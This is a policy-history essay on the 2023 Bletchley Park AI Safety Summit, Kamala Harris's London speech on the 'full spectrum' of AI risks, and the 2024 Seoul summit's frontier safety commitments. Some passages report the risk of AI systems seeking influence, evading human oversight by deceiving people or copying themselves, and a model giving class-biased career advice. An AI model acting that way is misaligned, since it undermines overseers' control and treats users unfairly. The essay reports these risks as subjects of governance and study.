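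The fourth case comes closest to bridging the gap, because it concerns whole countries. If AI destroyed the public's ability to agree on facts, every other risk would become harder to govern. The evidence for this was thin in 2023. In a letter thanking Harris for the speech, the American campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2023) and 18 other organisations pointed to deepfake videos in Slovakia and a fake recording of the British opposition leader Keir Starmer. Such fakes clearly existed and spread, but the letter gave no evidence that they had changed how people voted.

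The harms Harris listed also have no common remedy. The man who loses his health plan needs a person to review the decision and an insurer that is liable for mistakes. The woman needs criminal law that covers the threat, and the father needs limits on what police may do with a computer's match. None of these remedies would stop someone from making a biological weapon. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the summit's first day, thought AI's risks were largely separate problems, and concluded in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that there was "no single such thing as AI safety". If he was right, a summit on Harris's full spectrum would in effect have been several separate meetings. But Sunak also had no special reason to use the name "AI Safety Summit" for a meeting about two of those problems.

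Martin also offered a better argument for Harris's priorities than her play on the word "existential". A decade or two earlier, he wrote, governments had worried in good faith about a "Cyber Pearl Harbor", a single devastating attack through computer networks. That threat turned out to be close to non-existent, and meanwhile they gave less attention to basic flaws in software, which led to data theft, intimidation and disrupted public services every day. He feared that governments would divide their effort on AI just as badly. One false alarm about a different technology is weak evidence about the chance of an AI catastrophe, but it does show that focusing on an imagined disaster can draw attention away from harms already happening.

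### What she announced

Harris brought several new measures with her. The White House gave the details in a fact sheet, the American Presidency Project's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023). They can be sorted by the kind of risk they addressed:

| Announcement | What it involved | Risks addressed |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute | A new body within the federal standards agency, NIST, to test models for dangerous capabilities and write guidance for regulators | Catastrophic misuse and present harms |
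| Draft rules for the government's own use of AI | Impact assessments, public notice and consultation, and ways to appeal | Present harms |
| Declaration on military AI | 30 countries joined an American text on lawful use, legal review, training and testing | Risks of military AI |
| Funding from ten foundations | More than $200 million for democracy and rights, workers, transparency, public-interest innovation and international rules | Mainly present harms |
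| Smaller measures | A hackathon to block fraudulent calls, a call for standards to label official and AI-made content, and a planned pledge on governments' use of AI | Present harms, including fraud and disinformation |

The institute was the only new measure that clearly covered both ends of the spectrum of risks Harris described. Its staff would have testers attack models to find dangerous abilities, and would advise regulators on algorithmic discrimination and on watermarking, which marks AI-made content so people can recognise it.

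The military declaration fits neither side of the dispute well. The United States had first issued it in February, and it mainly called for armed forces to use AI within international humanitarian law. Careful testing might reduce the chance that a weapon acts in ways its operators did not intend, but the text did not cover the general-purpose models on Sunak's agenda. The 30 countries included Britain but not China, which had joined the United States in signing the Bletchley Declaration that day.

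The money came from private foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Open Society and Mozilla, not from the American government. Mozilla had signed the open letter earlier that week.

Most of the new items dealt with present harms, in keeping with the speech, but many were still in draft, voluntary or left to foundations. The firmest duty on AI companies that Harris described came from Biden's order, which required developers to give the government their safety test results. That duty was aimed chiefly at the advanced models that worried Sunak, so in practice the administration was stricter about frontier risks than the speech might suggest.

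The announcements would also have done little for the people in her four cases. The draft rules applied only to federal agencies, not to private insurers or to the cities, counties and states that employ most American police. Labels on AI-made images may help voters recognise a fake, but they don't protect a woman whose partner threatens to send one to her family. Harris said that existing consumer and privacy laws applied to AI companies, and by calling for legislation she admitted that the White House could not do the rest alone.

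### Friction over timing

Some British executives and MPs suspected that Washington was trying to overshadow Sunak. *US Vice President Harris calls for action on 'full spectrum'* (MacAskill and Coulter, 2023) reports that Harris had also invited several research groups to a closed event at the embassy on 1 November, which meant some guests might have to leave Bletchley Park early. Sachin Dev Duggal, founder of the London company Builder.ai, called this "a huge issue" that undermined the summit's core focus. A source in Britain's technology department said an American "policy blitz" was not necessarily bad, but added, "We would obviously prefer it if guests didn't leave early."

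Anand Menon, who directed the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, said in Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) that the United States had "definitely cut across the summit". He called the timing insensitive because Sunak was trying to show that Britain was in the lead. The new American institute was a particular difficulty because Sunak had promised the "world's first AI safety institute" only the week before, and the United States, his closest ally, was home to most of the leading AI companies.

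Officials on both sides denied any quarrel. A British official told Bloomberg that Washington had informed London of its plans for the institute months earlier and that the announcement was meant to coincide with the summit. An American official said the two governments had worked very closely on both the summit and the new policies. These accounts answer the charge that the institute was an ambush, but they do not explain why Harris needed to give a separate speech on the same afternoon or hold a private event that drew guests away.

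The American official who briefed reporters said that Harris would "re-assert US global leadership on AI" and present American domestic policy as a model for the world. Her aides told Eugene Daniels and Vincent Manancourt of Politico, whose report appears in the Tech Oversight Project's *FLASHBACK* (2024), that one of her aims was to tell other countries, including Britain, that the American approach should be their blueprint. "You're picking up what we're putting down," one aide said. Bloomberg wrote that Harris gave the speech away from the summit to get more press attention, and that her team was pleased with the result.

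Officials also told Politico that Harris did not like to travel "empty handed". From June onwards she had pressed colleagues for a timetable for the executive order, and she wanted it finished before the trip. Martin suggested that people in a more optimistic country might have said that a smaller power's summit had forced the superpower to act. The two accounts are compatible, since Sunak's summit gave Washington a deadline and Washington then used the occasion to promote its own work.

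Britain was in a weak position to object. Its AI industry had attracted $4.4 billion of investment the year before, less than a tenth of what American AI attracted. Sunak had also sought Biden's backing before announcing the summit in June, and the event would have looked much less impressive without a senior American guest.

Sunak welcomed Harris to Downing Street that evening and told her that her speech had been "incredibly significant", as Bilbassy-Charters recorded. When Politico asked whether Washington had upstaged him, he replied, "I think actually the opposite." The next day James Cleverly, the Foreign Secretary, also played down the suggestion, and TIME's *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023) quotes him as saying, "This isn't about hoarding, this is about sharing." A host would be unlikely to say anything else about an ally's vice president,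 so these remarks are poor evidence of what British ministers thought in private.

In Nover's *Did the US steal the UK’s AI thunder*, the analyst Dev Saxena said that Downing Street had put on "a great event" and that the White House had published the most detailed AI policy any American administration had produced.

### Friction over the framing

The disagreement about which risks mattered was quieter. Daniels and Manancourt called the speech "a gentle rebuke" to a summit with a "laser focus" on existential risk, and White House officials confirmed that Harris had deliberately included the passage on present harms. In the briefing beforehand, the official had said that many people in the debate wanted governments to prioritize catastrophic threats above everything else, and that Harris was using her time in Britain to argue for addressing other harms too.

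Matt Clifford told reporters at Bletchley Park the same day that the distinction between short-term and long-term risks was "overblown", a point he later repeated to MPs. He said companies were already training models in some cases 50 times more powerful than current ones. "These are near term risks," he said. This was a fair reply to anyone who thought the frontier dangers were decades away, but Harris had not made that argument. She had asked who was being harmed, and a biological attack, even as soon as 2024, would be a different problem from a biased face-recognition match.

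The UK government's account of the Downing Street meeting partly accommodated Harris's concerns. *PM meeting with US Vice President Kamala Harris* (2023) says the two leaders discussed the risks of frontier AI, "including issues like bias and disinformation". Five weeks earlier, the scope paper had left both subjects to other forums. Governments often mention a visitor's priorities out of courtesy, so the wording is weak evidence of a change of mind. The American account, Harris's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting with Prime Minister Rishi Sunak*, stressed democratic values and technology that "equitably improves people's lives".

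Harris's speech came too late to alter the summit's main text, the Bletchley Declaration, which the British government had published at the start of the day. Any American influence on its wording must have come through earlier negotiations. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told TIME that the summit's scope seemed to have moved towards nearer-term risks late in the preparations. She welcomed the change but did not say who was responsible for it.

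### How people judged the speech

The Tech Oversight Project and its allies, including two large teachers' unions and the digital-rights group Access Now, saw their own arguments in Harris's speech and praised her for "shifting public attention" to harms already under way. Michael Frank, in CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, thought she had "channeled" the criticism of the summit more diplomatically than many sceptics had. Toccara Baker, an American marketing executive in the audience, told Politico that Harris had brought the subject "down to a level for people to really think about".

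Martin compared Harris with Sunak, who had been trying to warn of extinction while advertising AI's benefits. He thought she handled this tension "a little more deftly", because she did not dismiss existential risks but made clear that Washington was focused on practical problems.

The harshest review was The Spectator's *Kamala Harris doesn’t get AI* (2023), which dismissed the speech as "14 minutes of waffle". Its writer, who attended, objected that people already wrongly imprisoned each other, spread lies and threw pensioners off health plans without AI, which was supposed to make up for human error. He thought Harris had fallen back on the familiar language of civil rights, when the real issue might be a badly programmed technology that kills everyone.

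The first objection has some merit, because Harris offered no evidence that algorithms make these mistakes more often than officials do. But a single faulty program can repeat its mistake across a whole country, and the person affected may find a computer harder to argue with than a clerk. The second objection doesn't account for what Harris conceded about weapons near the start of her speech, though she spent far less time on them than on her own announcements.

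American Republicans were unimpressed too. The party's national committee circulated clips of the speech, including her line about disinformation and democracy, according to the Washington Examiner. The Spectator predicted that AI would soon divide people along party lines. The "tech-y right" would fear extinction, while Harris's side would see that fear as a cover for bias and other real problems.

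That was too simple a reading of Harris. When she became the likely Democratic candidate for president the following summer, Transformer's *What Kamala Harris means for AI regulation* used the same speech to argue that she took the existential risks of AI seriously, citing her remarks about weapons and her view that voluntary commitments were not enough. The speech supports both readings because she never said how governments should divide their effort between the two kinds of harm. That made it easy for people on either side to agree with her, but it left out a decision that the summit had to make because it had only two days.

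### Civil society and the guest list

Harris may have done more for the critics before the summit than in her speech. Her office helped ensure that the British government invited civil-society leaders, according to an anonymous source cited in ITPro Today. The article listed three expected attendees: Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, the AI researcher Deb Raji, and Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office. It did not say whether any of them were invited because of Harris. If the source was right, pressure from the US government had widened the guest list before the open letter appeared. This would also help explain why American organisations were so prominent among the rights groups at Bletchley Park and British ones so scarce.

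Harris planned to continue the argument inside the summit. Before the second day's closed session with executives and civil-society representatives, a White House official said Harris would tell them that no conversation about AI's future could sideline workers, rights advocates, researchers or members of affected communities (Green, 2023, *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023*). The open letter had made nearly the same complaint.

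Reporters asked Harris afterwards whether the other leaders now understood the full spectrum of risks better. She replied that the American voice had been "significant" and that giving civil society "an equal voice at the table" had been a priority (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters*). She thanked Sunak for including civil society and did not mention that no trade union was on his list.

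## 1 and 2 November 2023: what was discussed and agreed at Bletchley Park

After the opening speeches on the first day of the summit, guests divided into four roundtables on the risks of frontier AI, and later into four more on what companies, governments and scientists should do about them. The fullest record of these closed sessions is the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of short notes that officials discussed with each chair and published the same day. The notes list conclusions without naming who argued for them, so it is hard to tell how much support each one had.

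### The first day's roundtables

François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's industry minister, chaired the discussion of misuse. Participants thought the best models of the day, such as GPT-4, made it "slightly easier" for people with little skill to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons. They expected the danger to grow as models improved and spread. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the session on unpredictable advances. His group worried particularly about models that anyone can download, because developers cannot recall one that turns out to be dangerous.

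Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, led the session on loss of control. Participants considered existing systems fairly easy to control, since they needed human prompts and usually failed at long plans. They agreed that current models posed no existential risk, and were unsure whether anyone could ever build a system that largely escaped human oversight. But they lacked the evidence to rule out such a threat, and thought it might justify restrictions on some frontier development, or even a pause. This gave some support to critics who had complained of speculation, since the group was considering a pause over a danger it could not show to be possible, while British ministers had proposed nothing so drastic for harms already on record.

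The session on bringing frontier AI into society, chaired by former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, came closest to the critics' concerns. Participants concluded that the risks posed by existing frontier models were "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". They used "existential" much as Kamala Harris did in London that afternoon, whereas Teo's group meant a threat to humanity's survival.

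Schaake's group thought governments already had many of the tools they needed. It wanted them to clarify how existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property applied to AI. It also wanted testers to go beyond fixed sets of questions by following whole tasks in the places where people use a model, testing over time and measuring social effects. It said governments could set an example through the technology they bought and could study their own systems. It also said they should give ordinary citizens, including young people, a role on advisory boards.

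Much of this matched what the signatories of the open letter wanted. But the session, like the rest of the summit, was limited to frontier AI. Neither the system that discriminated against Dutch parents nor the face-recognition software that British police used was a frontier model. The published conclusions also leave out dismissal by algorithm and surveillance at work.

Participants in the second set of roundtables returned several times to wider harms. The national policy group, chaired by Rebecca Finlay of the non-profit Partnership on AI, wanted governments to address existing risks as well as emerging ones, and rejected the idea that regulation and innovation are opposites. The international group, led by Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, made narrowing global inequalities one of three priorities for the next year. The scientists' group, led by the government's chief scientific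 adviser Angela McLean, wanted AI vendors to bear the burden of proving their products safe and thought the public should have more of a say.

The UK minister Michelle Donelan chaired the session on developers. Participants concluded that company safety policies had to improve within months and did not replace "the need for governments to set standards and regulate", although her government was not planning to legislate.

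### The demonstration of class bias

Researchers from the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) opened the discussions with ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of control and unpredictable progress. For societal harm, they tested whether a large language model would give different career advice to teenagers from different backgrounds. The AI Safety Institute (2024), the government body that grew out of the taskforce, later described the method.

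Researchers invented profiles of teenagers with various school subjects, hobbies and personalities. They varied the teenager's sex and the parents' occupations, which stood in for social class. The model acted as the teenager's friend, as some apps do, and recommended a main career.

In one example, the teenager liked French and history. When researchers told the model that the parents were affluent, it recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4%. When they told it that the parents were less affluent, it recommended becoming a diplomat 13% of the time and a historian 74%.

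That is a very large difference, but the institute published figures for only this example and did not name the model or give the number of trials, so it is unclear how typical the result was. The institute wrote that the demonstrations were meant to show policymakers the state of the field, not to present robust research.

Matt Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the model gave less ambitious advice if the user seemed to be working class. He thought it was a matter of semantics whether this was a safety question, but said most people in the room wanted the next generation of models to deal with it.

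The demonstration supported his claim that the organisers had not excluded bias. But it also weakened the government's case for leaving discrimination to other forums, because the bias came from a general-purpose model, the kind the summit was about. A teenager who took the advice could not know that a richer classmate had received a different answer. Still, this was one short presentation, and the open letter's complaint had been about balance.

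### Two meetings on the second day

Sunak's session on 2 November was for governments Clifford called "like-minded" and the nine AI developers on that day's separate invitation list. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as the companies, the European Union and ten countries, including Britain, the United States, Japan and South Korea. They discussed testing new models for dangers to national security and the public.

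China was absent from this session, and some press reports suggested a disagreement. Clifford told MPs there had been none. He said China was absent because Chinese AI companies did not serve customers abroad, Western ones did not serve customers in China, and the tests would be intrusive enough to require long-standing cooperation on security. The UK government's 16 October programme had announced two parallel meetings, which fits his claim that the separation was not a late change.

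Donelan chaired the other meeting, to which the organisers invited ministers from all 28 countries, including China. The ministers mainly discussed a joint scientific report on AI. But according to the second day's notes, also in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) series, they also discussed disinformation, and deepfakes that might affect the many elections due in 2024. They wanted governments and industry to act together quickly on this subject, which the scope paper had left to other forums.

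Other sessions that day, under Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden and Foreign Secretary James Cleverly, dealt largely with AI's benefits, such as better cancer diagnosis and public services.

### The place of civil society

Civil society had a real role on the first day. Schaake, Finlay and Cuéllar all belonged to organisations listed under academia and civil society on the guest list, and as chairs they could influence the published conclusions. No chair came from a trade union or a group that mainly campaigned for people's rights.

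An invitation also brought informal access to other delegates. Schaake told GZERO Media that guests had to pass through security between 7 and 8 in the morning for a programme that began at 10:30, which left time for a long reception over coffee. People at the AI Fringe could question a minister after a speech, but they did not have those hours with the delegates.

Civil society had a smaller part on the second day. According to the UK government's summary, civil-society representatives met world leaders and AI developers. Kak, speaking for the AI Now Institute, argued that companies should not release AI systems widely until they had shown that they had dealt with the risks and complied with existing law. She asked "safety for whom?" and repeated two of the examples Harris had given the day before.

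The summary lists a similar idea among the "more ambitious policies" that participants left for later summits. Governments would presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, possibly including models already in use. The summary does not identify who proposed this. Participants also suggested giving the companies' voluntary commitments legal force. So critics could put far-reaching proposals to the people in charge, but the day's agreement on testing names only governments and companies as participants.

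### The Bletchley Declaration beside the scope paper

In the declaration that the UK government published on the first day, the participating countries covered more ground than the UK government had in September:

| Subject | Scope paper, September | Bletchley Declaration, November |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | General-purpose models at least as capable as the best of the day, and some dangerous narrow systems | Almost the same definition |
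| Misuse and loss of control | The summit's two subjects | Still the central frontier risks, with special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology |
| Scale of harm | Misuse could cause "significant harm, including the loss of life" | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not |
| Bias and discrimination | Left to other forums and national policy | Fairness and bias mitigation need attention |
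| Human rights | Not mentioned | Mentioned three times, as something to protect and as something AI could help people enjoy |
| Misinformation | Left to other forums and national policy | Deceptive content is a risk, and frontier AI may amplify disinformation |
| Work | Mass automation left to other forums and national policy | Employment is one of the areas where AI is in use and poses risks, but automation is not mentioned |
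| Developing countries | Not mentioned | Help with building AI capacity and closing the digital divide |
| Participation | A small group that had already worked on the subject | Governments, companies, civil society and academia need to work together |

The broader scope is clearest in the declaration's opening paragraphs. The governments acknowledged "significant risks" in areas of daily life such as housing, health and justice. They called human rights, fairness, privacy and related issues "critically important" and affirmed the "necessity and urgency" of addressing them. This was much stronger than the scope paper's assurance that Britain did not mean to minimise such risks.

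But the governments still treated frontier AI separately from the wider issues. They recognised wider problems, such as an algorithm wrongly refusing someone a loan, but created no new process for dealing with them. Instead, they welcomed work in existing forums and resolved to cooperate there. They set an agenda of their own only for frontier AI. They would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop national policies, including safety tests and more openness from developers. They also promised to support an international research network on frontier safety.

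The list of issues also leaves out one of the five principles in Britain's own white paper, that people should have a way to challenge decisions. This principle would matter most to that loan applicant.

### Whether criticism widened the agenda

The open letter of 30 October cannot explain the society session, because the government's programme, published two weeks earlier, already included it and listed bias and election disruption among its topics. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit's day one agenda revealed* (2023) also reported that societal subjects were on the agenda. Officials left out the word "bias" when they described the session in their notes on 1 November. They gave no reason, but the demonstration suggests that the subject itself remained.

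The taskforce announced the demonstration on the day the letter came out, so it was not a response to the letter either. The report announcing it also named Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in evaluating the social harms of AI, as a recruit. The UK government had included a chapter on societal harms in its discussion paper the week before.

The declaration was also drafted early. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, described a draft dated 16 October and reported that officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October. The officials may have missed that date, but 28 countries and the European Union could hardly have renegotiated the text between Monday's letter and Wednesday's publication.

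The governments changed the draft before they published it. The October draft called misuse and loss of control "the most significant" frontier risks, and warned of AI systems that "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The final version called these risks "substantial" and referred to "unintended issues of control" instead of systems seeking influence. The governments also replaced "dangerous" capabilities with "harmful" or "significant" ones, but kept the reference to possible catastrophic harm.

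These edits made the text less alarming, but they do not show when the passages on fairness and human rights were added. Milligan and Deutsch quoted nothing on either subject from the draft, though they were reporting its most newsworthy lines and could easily have left out standard diplomatic language about rights.

Criticism from before the letter is a more plausible influence. Donelan met civil-society groups the week before the UK government published the summit's objectives in early September. That meeting did not keep bias on the agenda, since the scope paper left it out three weeks later. Campaigners kept objecting to the narrow focus over the next three weeks, after which the society session appeared in the programme. The first two official consultation events also took place in that period, but left little time to change the programme. In the UK government's account of the consultation,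 Donelan said, as ministers tend to say about consultations, that people's views had "helped shape" the discussions at Bletchley Park.

Other governments had more direct power over the declaration because they had to agree to it. The United States favoured a wider meaning of safety, as Harris's speech showed. Clifford told MPs that his team had spoken to American officials weekly and then daily before the summit.

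There is less evidence that the European Union pushed for more on fairness. According to Milligan and Deutsch, the European Commission wanted the agreement to fit its own AI legislation, but it stressed concerns about cyberattacks and loss of control. Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had reason to want the passages on development, although no published record shows who proposed them.

When Greg Clark asked which points had been hardest to agree, Clifford named open-source models, the place of poorer countries in a market that a few companies dominated, and how far bias and unequal economic effects were safety issues. His answer suggests the wording on fairness was a compromise between governments. Months of public criticism may have strengthened those who wanted a broader text, but the letter itself probably did not change it.

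### The attendees' statement

Some civil-society guests were dissatisfied even with the wider agenda. Seven organisations and five individuals signed a joint statement, the AI Now Institute's *As leaders look to international dialogues, civil society summit attendees urge prioritizing*. The signatories included AI Now, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, Alondra Nelson and Schaake.

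They wanted governments to start by enforcing laws that already applied to AI. Where those laws fell short, they said, governments should require independent tests throughout a system's life, make someone legally liable when it causes harm and let regulators impose penalties. They rejected voluntary measures as inadequate and argued that safety rules help innovation, citing cars, aircraft and medicines as examples.

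Like the signatories, the British government relied on existing law as a first step, but the two sides disagreed about whether regulators needed more powers. Officials saw no evidence yet that they did, whereas the signatories thought a decade of documented discrimination, privacy failures and other harms was enough evidence.

The signatories set three priorities for any new safety institute:

- Researchers should study AI where people actually use it, as well as in laboratories, and ask whether a task needs AI at all.
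- Research that informs policy should be independent of industry, and companies should not "assign and mark their own homework".
- Governments should not wait for further research before requiring transparency and testing.

Sunak used the same image at the end of the summit, when he said of companies that test their own models that "we shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework", as Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reported. But he was presenting a voluntary agreement. Clifford told MPs that the new institute was negotiating its access with the companies and had not asked for full copies of their models, because it could test for risks in the form the public would use. The signatories wanted regulators and researchers to set the terms of access.

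The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, signed the statement alongside the AI Now Institute, one of the sharpest critics of the focus on such risks. Neither had to give up its priorities, because independent tests and legal liability would help against both a discriminatory benefits system and a model that could help someone build a weapon. This is some evidence for Emran Mian's view that people had exaggerated the split between the two camps. The evidence is limited because the other six groups on the guest list concerned mainly with extreme risks did not sign, and it is not known whether anyone asked them to.

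### An institute, a scientific report and a promise to test

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit. Mian told MPs that the government had committed £100 million for that financial year and the next, and would maintain that level of funding until the end of the decade. The UK government's founding paper for the institute lists several dangers of AI, including chatbots that encourage harmful acts or give biased advice. Gina Raimondo, whose department would host the new American institute, endorsed cooperation at Bletchley Park but added that "we will compete as nations", according to BNN Bloomberg (2023).

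The countries also agreed to support an independent report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. According to the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award in computing, to lead it. Clifford compared it to the work of the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate change research. Each country would nominate an expert without large commercial interests, and the report would summarise existing research without making recommendations.

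The British government had included this plan in papers it circulated with the October draft, so the idea could not have come from the last two official consultation events. One MP, Aaron Bell, worried that a report that so many people had to agree on would be out of date at once. The report lasted longer than he feared, and AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) announced a second edition. The report gave all 28 countries a part in assessing the evidence, but its subject was again frontier AI.

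The testing agreement had the most immediate bearing on companies. Governments planned to build up their ability to test models and to share results with one another where this was safe. The tests would run before and after release and cover "significant societal harms" as well as national security. This scope, too, was wider than misuse and loss of control.

The agreement on testing is weaker than the British government's description of it. In its summary of the summit, the government wrote that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next models before release. The participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests, but no company promised in the text to submit a particular model, or to hold one back if it failed, so the agreement's value depended on what the companies did in 2024.

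Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others also announced an £80 million programme to support responsible AI in Africa. South Korea agreed to co-host a smaller virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to hold the next full summit a year later.

### First assessments

Many early reviewers thought the summit went better than expected. On the first day, Meyer (2023) called the declaration a solid start, in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer*. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* counted the British and American institutes among the major tangible results. Clifford was especially pleased that China had signed the declaration.

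Ciaran Martin, the former cybersecurity chief, did not believe in killer robots but gave the government credit. He told the University of Oxford that the alternative to this summit was not a better one but "nothing at all". This is a fair reply to people who thought Sunak should have stayed out of the subject, but not to those who complained about exclusion, since the summit could still have taken place with a few union seats.

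The Conversation's *Bletchley declaration* recalled a fear that the word "safety" would turn AI regulation into a technical matter for experts. It concluded that this worry had proved "somewhat misplaced" because the declaration also covered human rights and development. The declaration does raise both subjects, but its commitments address them much less.

In *After the Summit* (2023), the policy consultant Ben Hawes and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who had just joined a United Nations advisory body on AI, considered the summit a success in many ways. They noted that the governments had recognised everyday harms but left them out of their resolutions. They thought it reasonable to suspect that large technology companies had influenced the summit's focus, but offered no direct evidence. They also doubted that work on long-term risks had held back cooperation on nearer ones, which was already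 under way elsewhere.

They found the criticism of the guest list harder to answer. They wrote that many organisations that champion human rights and safety had been missing, and that future meetings should include these groups where they could affect decisions.

Bell asked whether the meetings in South Korea and France would also focus on safety. Clifford said that both countries had accepted on that basis, but that "it will be for the hosts" to decide.

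## May 2024: Seoul adds innovation and inclusivity

Matt Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that South Korea and France had accepted Britain's pitch for two more AI safety summits. The organisers wanted the Korean meeting within six months because the technology was moving fast. Emran Mian thought Britain had "set a lot of the tram lines" by hosting first.

By April 2024, the summit's title no longer included the word "safety". The UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024) announced an "AI Seoul Summit" that the two countries would co-host on 21 and 22 May. It gave no reason for the new name. TechInformed wondered whether the organisers wanted to avoid confusion with the AI Summit at London Tech Week or to include concerns other than safety. The agenda supports the second explanation. The UK government's *About the AI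 Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) listed safety, innovation and inclusivity as three "critical priorities".

The summit was much smaller than the one at Bletchley Park. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Rishi Sunak chaired a 90-minute video call of leaders on the Tuesday evening, and ministers met in Seoul for just over three hours the next afternoon, according to the timetable in The Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*. A Korean forum on the Wednesday streamed its expert sessions to the public.

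### What "inclusive" meant

Ten countries and the European Union agreed the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) on the first day. The leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". A longer statement by ministers from 27 countries and the EU followed on the second day, and the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both. Between them, the two texts use inclusivity to cover four things:

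- **Access to AI:** education and digital skills, and narrower gaps within and between countries.
- **A share of the benefits:** AI that serves everyone, "including vulnerable groups", and reflects different cultures and languages.
- **Developing countries:** joint research, training and a place in international discussions.
- **Participation:** work with companies, academia and civil society, and a promise to "actively include a wide range of international stakeholders".

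Only the promise of participation comes close to what the open letter's signatories had asked for. They wanted the workers and communities most exposed to AI to help decide what happened to them. At Seoul, governments mostly promised people a share of what AI would produce. A warehouse worker can benefit from cheaper medicines designed with AI and still have no say over the software that sets her shifts. When governments did promise participation, they did not specify who the stakeholders were or what part they would have.

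In their statement, the ministers say that AI should reduce employees' burden "while protecting rights and safety", and that workers need new skills. Neither text mentions trade unions, bias or discrimination. The Bletchley Declaration had said that fairness and bias needed attention, so the Seoul summit, despite its theme of inclusivity, produced a weaker text on the signatories' main subject than the one they had criticised.

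The planned programme had been broader. Under the heading of sustainability and resilience, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) listed effects on jobs, mass-produced misinformation and "unethical bias", all of which the scope paper had left to other forums in 2023. It also listed energy use, which received the most attention of the four in the final statement. Ministers encouraged low-power chips and efficient data centres. South Korea, a major chipmaker, had planned to present its own ideas on the subject.

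The ministers' statement covered present harms, but under safety. The ministers thought it imperative to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks", including those of systems already in use. Kamala Harris had used almost the same phrase in London. The ministers also encouraged organisations to "remedy adverse impacts", but did not say who should provide a remedy to, for example, someone wrongly refused a loan.

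### The frontier work continued

The same ministers were more specific about extreme risks than the governments at Bletchley Park had been. They agreed to work out thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be "severe" without safeguards. For example, a model might help people outside governments make chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. In 2023 governments had softened a draft passage about AI systems seeking influence, but six months later ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a plainer description of loss of control. China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration, took part in the ministers' discussions but did not sign.

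Companies also promised more than they had in November. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) named 16 companies that had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

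The full text is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI rules. Each company would assess its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, during training. It would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk was intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them, and publish all this as a safety framework before the next summit, in France. If safeguards could not keep a model below the thresholds, the company would not develop or release it.

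Companies had begun publishing policies of this kind in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, the model-testing group formerly called ARC Evals. The new element at Seoul was that 16 companies made the same promises together. But each company would choose its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and judge whether it had crossed them. It could also withhold commercially sensitive information from the public. It had to explain only "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public were involved in assessing its models, so a company that consulted nobody could comply by saying so.

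Earlier promises gave some reason to doubt the new ones. At Bletchley Park, four developers had agreed to open their models to the AI Safety Institute before release. In late April, Politico reported that three of them had not yet done so. Computer Weekly asked DSIT whether voluntary promises were enough, and its article *AI Seoul Summit* quotes the department's reply that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

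METR counted 20 signatories in its December 2025 update. Twelve companies had published policies, including ten of the original 16 signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral, Inflection, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute among those that had not. The policies deal mainly with biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. Only Cohere's and Nvidia's include unlawful discrimination. The companies could have covered more risks, because the commitments let them decide which severe risks to include.

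The governments in the leaders' session also agreed that their safety institutes would cooperate as a network. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024) called this one of the summit's substantive results, since Japan, South Korea and Canada had by then announced institutes of their own. In December 2025, after calls led by Britain, the network's members replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science" (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*).

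### Bias and jobs in the scientific report

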